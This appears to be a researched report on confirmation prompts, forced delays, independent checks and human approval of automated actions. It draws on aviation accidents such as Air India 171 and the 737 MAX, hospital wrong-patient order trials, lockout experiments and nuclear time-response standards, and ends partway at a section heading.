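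Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. In a preliminary factual report a month later, India's investigators said that both fuel control switches had moved from RUN to CUTOFF about a second apart, moments after take-off. On the voice recording, one pilot asks why the other cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. The switches returned to RUN roughly ten seconds later, but the aircraft had lost too much height for the restart to save it, according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026).

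In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism. They were still examining the thrust control module, according to *Air India Crash* (IANS, 2026). The finding on the locking mechanism makes one mechanical explanation less likely, but it does not establish who or what moved the switches, or why. *Indien* (2026), a German aviation news article, noted on 3 August that there was still no comprehensive report.

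A pilot must lift each fuel cut-off switch over a stop before it will move, which guards against accidental knocks. The switch does not require the other pilot's agreement. Confirming with each other before cutting off fuel is only a habit the two pilots share, so if one skips it, the other learns of the action afterwards.

### What makes a check independent

A checker needs information that did not come from the person they are checking. In the Hawaii alert, the colleagues who could have stopped it had heard the word "exercise" for themselves. At Cali, the map or the coordinates could have provided independent information, but the chart could not. The simplest way to keep a check independent is to ask an open question. "Which engine has failed?" makes the second pilot read the instruments before answering, whereas "Number two, confirm?" invites a yes. No experiment described here compares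 the two wordings. The first officer's half-changed answer at Kegworth is a reminder that an open question only helps if the person asking it also looks at the instruments.

Separating the check from the action in time also matters, though its value depends on what the action can do before the check. Somebody who checks a valve an hour later, alone and from their own copy of the procedure, isn't influenced by the first person's pointing or confident tone. An hour is too late for an engine fuel lever, so pilots have to create the separation beforehand by finishing the diagnosis before anyone reaches for a control. A later check can also mislead if the action has changed the symptoms. After the Kegworth crew closed the wrong throttle, the smooth running that followed suggested they had closed the correct one.

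The checker must also be able to stop the action. DOE recommends training both performers and verifiers to keep a questioning attitude and avoid undue influence. This is good advice, but the performer can still act when the verifier objects. An interlock that needs two people's inputs gives the checker a veto. A nuclear plant can use one on a bypass switch, but it would be dangerous on an engine fire control because one of the pilots may be incapacitated when the engine catches fire. The veto there has to be a spoken "stop" that the other pilot has practised obeying.

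## What do controlled experiments show about prompts and forced delays?

Accident reports can't show how many errors a prompt prevents. When a prompt leads someone to cancel a mistaken action, there is no accident to investigate, so the reports mostly describe prompts that failed, and they include no comparison group doing the same work without the prompt. The best controlled evidence comes from hospitals, where clinicians place millions of orders by computer, and from laboratories that study how people use software. Prompts and short delays usually reduced errors in these studies, but in a randomised trial that compared two prompts, more than half of the errors remained even with the more effective one.

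### Orders for the wrong patient

A doctor can order the right drug while the wrong patient's record is open. Columbia University's *Our Impact* notes that voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year in an average hospital. Jason Adelman, a physician, and colleagues found a way to count them automatically, using software that looks for an order that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

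Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, confirmed that 170 of 223 events flagged in this way were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 such orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders.

ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) describes a randomised trial that ran from December 2010 to June 2011. It covered 4,028 clinicians, 901,776 ordering sessions and 3,281,544 orders. One group of clinicians saw no prompt, and the other two had to confirm the patient's identity before they could start an order.

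| Group | What the clinician had to do | Odds of a wrong-patient order, relative to no prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Click once on an alert showing the patient's name, gender and age | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Re-enter | Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

A single click cut the odds of an error by 16%, and re-entry cut them by about 40%. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so re-entry's larger effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

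The causes of the errors suggest why re-entry worked better. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in interviews held soon after the event, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders. Only 10.6% came from clicking a neighbouring name on a list, which researchers had earlier thought was the main cause. A doctor who returns from an interruption may think the screen still shows the patient they have in mind. They can click through an alert without checking this, but to type the initials and age they have to think about who the patient is.

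Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session. If the error rate was the same as in 2009, clinicians spent about two hours on re-entry for each wrong-patient order it prevented, by a rough calculation from these figures. Whether that is worth the time depends on how many of those orders would have hurt somebody, which the trial did not measure.

The counting method is also a weakness, because it detects only errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves. Spector and colleagues argue that these near misses have the same causes as the errors that reach patients, which seems right about how the errors begin. But the errors that reach patients are the ones nobody noticed in time, so a prompt that depends on clinicians noticing their errors might prevent fewer of those.

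### Adding a delay of two and a half seconds

In *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a prompt that clinicians could not close for 2.5 seconds. It appeared at the start of every ordering session in five New York emergency departments with a combined 250,000 visits a year. According to The Hospitalist, the prompt showed the patient's full name, birth date and medical record number.

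Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The study was not randomised, but the fall remained when Green and colleagues used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its original level. Clinicians evidently did not learn to ignore the prompt altogether, although other changes over the two years could also have affected the rate.

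Clinicians kept the prompt open for an average of 4.2 seconds, longer than required. They took 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise. The prompts added about two minutes to a shift, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error prevented.

The delay may not explain why Green's 30% looks better than the 16% that Adelman achieved with a click alone. Green's prompt also showed different details, to different clinicians, in busier departments with a higher error rate. A trial would have to show the same message with and without the delay to separate these effects.

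A Bronx hospital tested re-entry in its emergency department and reported the results in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). Clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth, and the ordering system did not let them continue after two wrong entries. Wrong-patient orders fell by 35%, from about six a week to four. This only weakly supports Adelman's result, because the pilot lasted eight weeks and had no control group. The department's share of all such errors in the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%. Together, these figures imply that errors elsewhere in the health system rose by more than half, which suggests that the counts were unsteady.

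The Bronx clinicians said they often realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If so, they noticed the error because the request for initials drew their attention to the patient, and the computer's comparison was needed only for errors they still missed.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that testing in the same project revealed two faults in the safeguard. Some orders went through with no prompt, and clinicians who misidentified a patient could not order anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. Staff fixed both faults, but the second could have delayed urgent treatment.

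### Preventing the error without a prompt

After Adelman's trial, US federal guidance recommended that clinicians verify a patient's identity when they place an order. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits hospitals, reports that Epic, one of the most widely used US record systems, built in a verification alert. Adelman then led a larger trial that casts doubt on how much such an alert adds.

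In one trial, clinicians using Epic saw the patient's photograph in the banner at the top of the record, in a pop-up they had to click, in both, or not at all. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2018), lists 10,426 participants, including clinicians who used a second record system. All three photograph displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*. Using the pop-up as well as the banner reduced these errors slightly more than the banner alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adelman concluded that adding the pop-up was probably not worth the extra alert fatigue.

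Two observational studies had similar results. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2,558,746 orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the banner showed a photograph. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of an error for patients with a photograph. Patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways the researchers could not adjust for, so the randomised trial is stronger evidence.

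Changing newborns' temporary names also reduced errors. Hospitals often used names such as "Babygirl Jackson", so one intensive care unit could hold several babies with nearly the same name. Adelman's team replaced these with names built on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, almost as much as with re-entry, and clinicians had nothing extra to do. This was a before-and-after study in one unit, but it makes sense that more distinct names would prevent mix-ups.

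Federal guidance, based on expert opinion, had recommended that electronic health record systems display only one patient's record at a time. In a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, this restriction did not reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing up to four open records.

### Why a short lockout helps and a longer one may not

After a crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, British railway engineers introduced the Welwyn Winder, a device that forced a delay by releasing signalling equipment only after the signalman had turned a handle for a couple of minutes. The signalman was meant to think about the manoeuvre while winding. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) used the device to raise two questions about its modern equivalents: how long should the wait be, and what stops the signalman from reading a newspaper?

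In computer research, a lockout usually means a short period when the system refuses input. (Lockouts in nuclear control rooms reject particular inputs at any time.) O'Hara and Payne found that people planned more carefully and solved problems better with a seven-second lockout than with a three-second one. Brumby, Back and colleagues found that when a lockout followed an interruption immediately, people made fewer errors on resuming the task, and resumed it faster once the lockout ended. This finding is particularly relevant to wrong-patient orders, many of which follow an interruption.

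Those experiments concern planning what to do next. A confirmation step is supposed to make people review what they have done, which doesn't help them finish sooner. Wiseman and colleagues added a checking stage to a number-entry task but did not force anyone to use it, and error rates did not fall.

Gould and colleagues tested whether a lockout, which briefly disables the Confirm button, would make people check what they had typed. In the laboratory, 33 students copied six-digit numbers from a list. After each number, they moved to a checking screen where the Confirm button worked immediately, after three seconds or after six seconds. In 16 of the 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two of the digits the student had typed.

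| Lockout | Swapped digits corrected | Students' own typing errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | About half |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 77% |

Almost all of the gain came from the first three seconds. Gould and colleagues fitted a trend to the results and concluded that longer lockouts improve checking, but the table gives little reason to prefer six seconds to three. Even with the longer wait, students who had been told to check and had nothing else to do confirmed about a third of the planted errors.

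The second experiment used results from 195 people who took part online, where they could do other things during lockouts of up to ten seconds. Longer lockouts still improved checking, but much less reliably than in the laboratory, explaining about 3% of the variation in missed errors rather than 13%. Ninety-one people switched to another window or tab during lockouts, a total of 880 times, and switching was more frequent when lockouts were longer. These counts leave out distractions the software could not detect, such as picking up a phone.

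Gould and colleagues explain this by comparing what people gain from each use of the time. Switching to another task and back takes a moment, so a very short lockout leaves hardly any time for the other task, and checking is the only alternative to doing nothing. A longer lockout leaves more time for the other task because switching still takes the same amount of time. Their statistical model predicted fewer than two switches in a session of 80 numbers if the lockout was shorter than about three seconds, and nearly ten at nine seconds.

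This explanation is good but unproven. Gould and colleagues did not randomly assign who had another task to do, and the online participants also differed from the students in age and setting. Longer lockouts did not make checking worse on average. They mostly took more time and annoyed people, with less benefit than the laboratory results had suggested.

Most participants strongly agreed that they had used the delay to check, yet 49 of the 195 caught none of the eight planted errors, so their self-reports were a poor guide to their checking. Control-room designers should expect similarly unreliable answers if they ask operators whether a delay helps them.

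### How quickly people stop reading

Researchers have measured habituation most directly with computer security warnings. In 2015, Anderson, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and then kept falling. So the habit Kletz noticed among operators, of pressing Enter twice, may begin much sooner than a designer would guess.

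In later work, Vance and colleagues followed people through a five-day working week and found that attention partly recovered overnight. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings while installing phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

Varying a prompt's appearance is easy, but it suits an office computer better than a control room, where operators need to recognise a display instantly. Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. An operator who dismisses dozens of trivial notices a day may treat a new, serious one as trivial if it has the same format. Serious confirmations should therefore look different from routine notices.

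Requiring input is another way to slow habituation. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared dialogs that only highlighted the important text with dialogs that briefly blocked the risky choice to send people back to that text. In one of the three experiments, people saw the same kind of message until they had learned to ignore part of it, and then that part changed to something important. People whose choice had been blocked were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

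Clearer wording doesn't help people who no longer read the box, but it determines what those who do read it can learn. The patient prompts may have stayed effective partly because the name changed from one session to the next, whereas "Are you sure?" is always the same. The two-year hospital result suggests that habituation makes a specific, useful prompt less effective but not useless.

Doctors describe the problem in similar terms. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who said they missed some alerts and used mental shortcuts to deal with others. The shortcuts are harder to detect than the missed alerts, because the computer records an answer whether or not the doctor thought carefully about it.

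### Comparing a click, re-entry, a delay and an undo period

These four devices make different demands on a person, and it is the demand that seems to matter most.

| Device | What the person has to do | How it fails | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare click | Press a button, with or without reading | The click becomes part of the action | 16% lower odds of a wrong-patient order |
| Re-entry of identity | Recall or look up the object, then type its details | The person copies the details of the wrong object from the screen | About 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient order |
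| Timed delay | Wait while the information is in view | The person does something else | 30% fewer wrong-patient orders, in combination with a prompt |
| Undo period | Nothing, unless they notice an error | Nobody notices in time, or the effect is irreversible | Clinicians cancelled 1.8% of orders within 30 minutes |

Re-entry has the best evidence, but extra effort discourages people from acting whether or not they are right. *LocknType* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested obstacles to using smartphone apps with 40 people in their daily lives. Requiring a button press stopped 13.1% of app use, and requiring people to type 30 digits stopped 47.5%. Those obstacles were meant to discourage use, but in a hospital or a control room, some of the abandoned actions would have been correct.

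An undo period adds no extra step when the action was right, which is nearly always. Figures from Spector and colleagues suggest that clinicians use it heavily. In one year they cancelled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within half an hour, though not all of these were errors. More than half of the cancellations made within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes, so a fairly short period covers many of them. Clinicians had already undone every error counted in the hospital trials. However, none of these experiments compared an undo period with a prompt, and undoing an order can't help if a nurse has already given the drug.

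### From hospital orders to pumps and autopilots

The hospital evidence is better than most laboratory evidence because it comes from trained people doing their real jobs under pressure. It applies best to errors of the same kind, in which someone takes the right action on the wrong object, such as a control room operator opening the soft control for the wrong pump. Students in the Korean soft-control experiments chose the wrong device about once in 250 opportunities, so such a prompt would have errors to catch.

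An operator re-entering the pump's code should take it from the written procedure, because a code copied from the window that is already open will match even when the pump is wrong. At Cali, retyping the beacon's letter would not have helped, because the chart and the computer used the same letter for different beacons.

The laboratory results carry over less well. Gould and colleagues point out that the numbers in their experiments were random and that errors had no consequences. An operator who knows that a flow of 15% is absurd might spot it faster than a student spots two swapped digits, so an even shorter lockout could be enough. But an operator with several alarms sounding has more reason than an online volunteer to turn to something else during a wait, and may be right to do so.

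Differences in frequency also complicate the comparison. Emergency doctors saw Green's prompt many times in a shift, while a reactor operator might see a particular warning once a year. The operator would be less habituated to the warning but also less practised at reading it. The 25 to 40% reductions in the hospital studies can't show which would matter more. The reductions also don't apply to a wrong diagnosis or a forgotten step.

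## When does waiting do more harm than acting at once?

Waiting does more harm than acting at once when the situation gets worse faster than a person can learn anything useful about it. Nuclear operators usually have time to wait because automatic systems handle the first minutes of an accident, but pilots who get a command to avoid a collision have a few seconds to respond.

### A model of the trade-off

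The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a designer is deciding whether to put a delay before an action. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $q$ the chance that the delay reveals a wrong action in time, $L$ the loss avoided by catching it, and $c$ the cost of waiting when the action is right. On average, the delay pays when

$$p \times q \times L > (1-p) \times c.$$

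Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, each wrong action would cause a loss of 1,000 (in dollars or any other unit), and the delay reveals 30% of the wrong actions. The delay then prevents an average loss of 3 per action, so it is worthwhile if waiting does less than about 3 in harm per action. This limit is small compared with a loss of 1,000 because, in 1,000 actions, the delay prevents three losses and holds up 990 correct actions. A pause of a few seconds, like the 2.5-second one in the New York emergency departments, can stay within this limit.

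| Situation | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Largest waiting cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Routine change by someone who no longer reads the prompt | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Hurried action in an emergency | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Shutting down a reactor that may be in trouble | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Stopping emergency cooling | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100,000 | 3,333 |

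An emergency strengthens one part of the case for a delay, because people in a hurry make more errors. The budget in the third row is therefore larger than in the first, even though the delay reveals a smaller share of the errors. But the actual harm from waiting usually decides whether a delay is worthwhile. If a leak or an approaching aircraft raises that harm to 100, delaying is far worse than acting at once.

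The last two rows differ only in the harm a wrong action would do. That difference is enough to justify having no confirmation prompts on the shutdown switch but a timer on the reset for emergency injection.

The value of $q$ also depends on how long the delay lasts. In a laboratory experiment by Gould and colleagues, a three-second lockout raised the share of planted errors that students corrected by 28 percentage points, and three more seconds added only 3 points. With the other values from the first row, the first three seconds give a benefit of 2.8 per action and the next three only 0.3. If the harm from waiting is 0.5 per second, the lockout should last about three seconds.

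The formula doesn't count correct actions that people abandon because of the delay. If they abandoned one in every 1,000, and each abandoned action caused a loss of 1,000, the budget in the first row would fall from 3 to 2.

### How nuclear plants make waiting cheap

Designers of nuclear plants reduce the harm from waiting by automating the urgent work. In most accidents that a plant must withstand, the protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling before the operators work out what is wrong. The operators can then take several minutes to diagnose the problem while the plant stays reasonably stable.

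Germany's 30-minute rule requires automatic systems to control a design-basis accident (one that the plant must withstand) for the first 30 minutes, so the safety analysis can't depend on anything an operator does in that time. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, so the rule now matters mainly as an example for designers elsewhere.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes standards, chose a calculation over a single fixed time. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests that an action had to pass before a safety analysis could credit it, which means counting on operators to perform it. If an action failed the tests, the designer had to automate it or redesign the system. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) calculated one interval for diagnosis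 and another for the operator's action. In outline, a designer could credit the action only if

$$t_{\text{available}} \ge t_{\text{diagnosis}} + t_{\text{action}}.$$

ANS published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in October 2024. It also covers how to validate the times and keep track of them, which is a sensible addition because a time that was realistic when the plant opened may not be after changes to its staff, procedures or controls. NRC reviewers similarly compare the time available with the time operators need, and they expect a plant to support its figures with evidence from trained crews.

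None of these rules forbids operators from acting sooner. They require only that the plant stay safe if nobody does. ANS intended the 1994 times only for design, not as a basis for the times in procedures or training. An operator who sees after two minutes that a pump has failed to start should start it.

A real ban on early action would have kept the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting back emergency injection after a few minutes, and the core would probably have survived. But at Davis-Besse, where the automatic systems had failed and the supervisor was already hesitating over feed-and-bleed, half an hour of enforced inaction could have been disastrous. A ban only on stopping protective systems would have helped at Three Mile Island without doing harm at Davis-Besse. The one-minute timer on safety injection is a mild version of this narrower ban.

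### Seconds in the cockpit

An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issues a command to climb or descend when another aircraft is roughly 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach. Its designers assumed that pilots would respond to the first command within about five seconds, and to a changed command in half that time. A pilot who asked the controller to confirm the command could use up much of the time when the manoeuvre would still work.

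The controller may also have worse information than the machine. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while their TCAS was commanding a climb. The crew descended, as did the other aircraft, which was following its own TCAS command. The two collided, killing all 71 people on board. The TCAS units had coordinated their commands, but the controller could not see those commands.

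A pilot also has to act quickly when the autopilot disconnects, because nobody is flying the aircraft until the pilot takes over. The FAA defines a warning as an indication that requires the crew to recognise a problem and act on it immediately.

Manufacturers have to show that a pilot can still recover the aircraft after taking a few seconds to respond to an autopilot failure. The FAA's circular on flight guidance systems, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), describes how to test this. Engineers introduce a fault, and the test pilot waits until an ordinary pilot could be expected to recognise it, then waits for a set reaction time before beginning to recover.

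| Phase of flight | Recognition of a sudden failure | Reaction after that | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 1 second | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Approach | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | 1 second | None | 1 second |

Manufacturers must normally assume that pilots take at least one second to recognise a failure. Slow failures can take much longer to notice. According to the circular, a gradual roll in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alert for steep banks.

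Like the nuclear times, these figures are allowances that designers make for slow human responses, not instructions to wait. A nuclear designer may have to allow for half an hour without help from the operators, and an autopilot designer for four seconds without help from the pilot.

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* (1965) already included the three-second and one-second delays, justifying them on the grounds that at least one pilot had to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. The eye-tracking studies of pilots make this justification hard to accept.

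### What the 737 MAX investigations found

Such assumptions failed badly in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A Lion Air aircraft crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one of the two sensors gave a falsely high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

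Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it at once, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement in the accidents, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the accident crews had to handle at the same time.

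Even without those distractions, pilots could be slow to respond. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.

On the Lion Air flight, the captain began to pull back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, well within the assumed time. Pulling did not stop the stabiliser, which moved for ten seconds before the captain countered it with the electric trim switches. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

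Pulling back on the control column was reasonable. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that this normally cuts off an electric motor that is trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop a runaway autopilot but not a runaway MCAS, and the pilots could not tell which of the two was moving the trim. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The stall warning had also been shaking the captain's control column since take-off, and the first officer had trouble finding the right checklist, which Barshi and colleagues see as a likely sign of stress.

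The captain first reacted fast enough, but the crew never correctly diagnosed the problem. A rule about reaction time covers only that first reaction, so doubling the assumed three seconds to six would have made little difference to a crew that needed minutes to work out what was wrong.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. It found no studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times, according to BNN Bloomberg, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the emergency. The panel asked the FAA to establish appropriate times (AIN, 2019).

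Progress since then has been slow. FAA (2021) slides mention plans for a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, has taken up the question of whose reactions to measure. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) responds to a call for a method of choosing pilots who represent the crews that will fly the aircraft. The choice matters because test pilots may well react faster than a tired airline crew.

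Asking the pilot to approve each MCAS command would have been a poor solution because MCAS was meant to act when the aircraft was close to a stall and the pilot was busy. Comparing the two sensors takes the computer almost no time and would have exposed the false reading. Boeing added this check when it redesigned MCAS. In the model, the check has a high $q$ and a $c$ close to zero, which no prompt to the pilot can match.

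### Slowing the machine instead of the person

A confirmation prompt takes about as long to answer for a small change as for a large one. A limit on the rate of change delays large changes more, which helps with typing errors because they are often large.

The two typing errors in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of soft controls show how much it can help to make changes gradually. The operator of the catalytic cracker entered a drop of 74 degrees instead of 2, and the operator changing a feed rate entered an increase of 925 gallons a minute instead of 25. Both changes were 37 times as large as intended. If the control system had limited the rate so that the intended change took one minute, the mistaken one would have taken 37 minutes, and the operator would have had time to notice and correct it. Instead, the excess feed raised the pressure so quickly that the plant had to release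 gas to the flare to be burned off.

The right response to an emergency is often a large change, so protective actions need to bypass the limit on large changes or have a separate limit that allows faster ones.

Rate limits also do little when an operator makes a change of the right size to the wrong equipment. The same study describes an operator who misread a display and moved three tons of water into the wrong chemical reactor, which was already full, causing a large spill of cyanide material. A slower transfer would have helped only if somebody had been watching the level in that reactor.

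Designers have to limit the total change as well as each step. Boeing capped a single MCAS command at 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, up from 0.6 degrees in an earlier design. But MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot used the trim switches, so repeated commands could move the stabiliser much further than a single command could. The redesigned function acts only once each time the sensors show a high angle of attack.

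Slow responses can themselves cause errors. An operator who sees no effect from a correction may add a second one, and both may then take effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study lists how delays affect the stability of control, especially in emergencies, among the questions that still need research.

Deferred execution, the principle behind the recycle folder, works for deleted files because nothing else depends on the file being gone. In a plant, an operator who thinks a valve has closed may start the next step while the valve is still open, so the display would have to show clearly that the command was pending. Norman warned that people come to rely on such a safeguard, so its failure can do more damage than never having had it.

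Taking a reversible step can be better than waiting, because the person learns from the result. Pilots who pull back the thrust lever of a failing engine before cutting its fuel can see how the aircraft responds, although the response can also mislead them, as it did at Kegworth.

Automatic intervention can work even when nobody notices the error. Examples are the relief system that sent the excess pressure to the flare and an automatic reactor shutdown. But it works properly only if the machine has correct information. MCAS also intervened automatically, and it acted on a false reading more than 20 times during the Lion Air flight.

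### Should stopping always take one action?

A common rule of thumb is that stopping a machine should take one action and starting it should take several. The rule fits reactor trips well but autopilots only partly, because engaging an autopilot also takes one action, and requiring another would add work at a busy time.

The rule fails when stopping is dangerous. In the emergency shutdown, a single command broke the pipe. A better design would still give the operator one button, but the button would start a tested sequence that closed the valves in the right order and at a safe speed. Operators would also need separate control of each valve in case part of the sequence failed.

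Stopping can also become dangerous partway through an action. The Lion Air captain's stall warning began as the aircraft was lifting off. Barshi and colleagues point out that abandoning the take-off by then would probably have sent the aircraft off the end of the runway. Pilots train to continue at that point, although stopping would have been the safe choice a few seconds earlier.

Switching off a machine may not undo the damage it has done. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still set for nose-down flight, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to the NTSB, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed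 the nose down again.

A better rule is that reaching a safer state should take one action and leaving it should take several. For a reactor, the safer state is usually shut down with the cooling running, so the rule matches the controls plants already have. An aircraft in flight has no state in which everyone can stop and think, so pressing a disconnect button can at most leave the pilot with an aircraft they can control.

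The FAA's circular includes a test for autopilots that don't disconnect when the pilot pushes against them. The test pilot deliberately opposes the autopilot for an extended period, then presses the disconnect button and assesses how the aircraft reacts. The Airbus that crashed at Nagoya would probably have failed this test, because its stabiliser was at its limit when the first officer disconnected the autopilots.

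## Can people judge an action that a machine asks them to approve?

People often can't judge the action, even when nothing happens without their agreement. In simulated descents, airline pilots often agreed to automation plans that conflicted with what they were trying to do. In a 2026 test of a coding tool, paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The pilots' errors suggest that people need to know what to expect from the machine and see what it will change, but many approval prompts show only the proposed command.

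### Pilots who could have refused

In principle, management by consent lets a person stop every error the machine makes. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots succeed in doing this. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse the automation's plan or step in.

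Data link lets controllers send clearances as digital messages that the aircraft's computers can load directly. With this system in mind, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divide the possible conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong for the flight. It may break another restriction or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way.

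Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the descent altitude restrictions. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path. But if the change is only to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. A pilot who checks the entry will see the correct runway and has no particular reason to look for missing restrictions.

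Requiring the pilots' consent failed, even though the automation could not act without it, because the pilots needed a reason to refuse as well as the chance. To find a reason, a pilot has to predict what the machine should do and compare its proposal with that prediction. Olson and Sarter found that pilots had difficulty making such predictions, and that the automation's poor feedback did little to help.

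Pilots also missed errors when they looked in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page showing evidence of an error did not notice it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Pilots in the mode-awareness studies had the same trouble with the words VNAV ALT.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator experiment, apparently part of the same research, in which the automation loaded clearances for the pilots. Pilots who had this help knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude higher than their own, and when the aircraft climbed, they were slow to intervene or tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly presumed faulty. Entering an altitude by hand makes the pilot read the number. In the hospital trial, typing a patient's details prevented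 more errors than clicking, seemingly for the same reason.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who had high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, which makes sense because they had less reason to check a clearance. But pilots who had low trust in the automation also detected conflicts poorly. Perhaps they used it less and so knew less about what to expect from it. This second finding counts against the common advice that people should trust machines less to review them better.

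Pilots nevertheless strongly preferred management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, to management by exception, where it acts first, in *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots. The reason they cited most was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. But time pressure also makes conflicts harder to detect, and under management by exception the pilot has to notice the problem without a prompt. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

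### From a proposed command to an approved one

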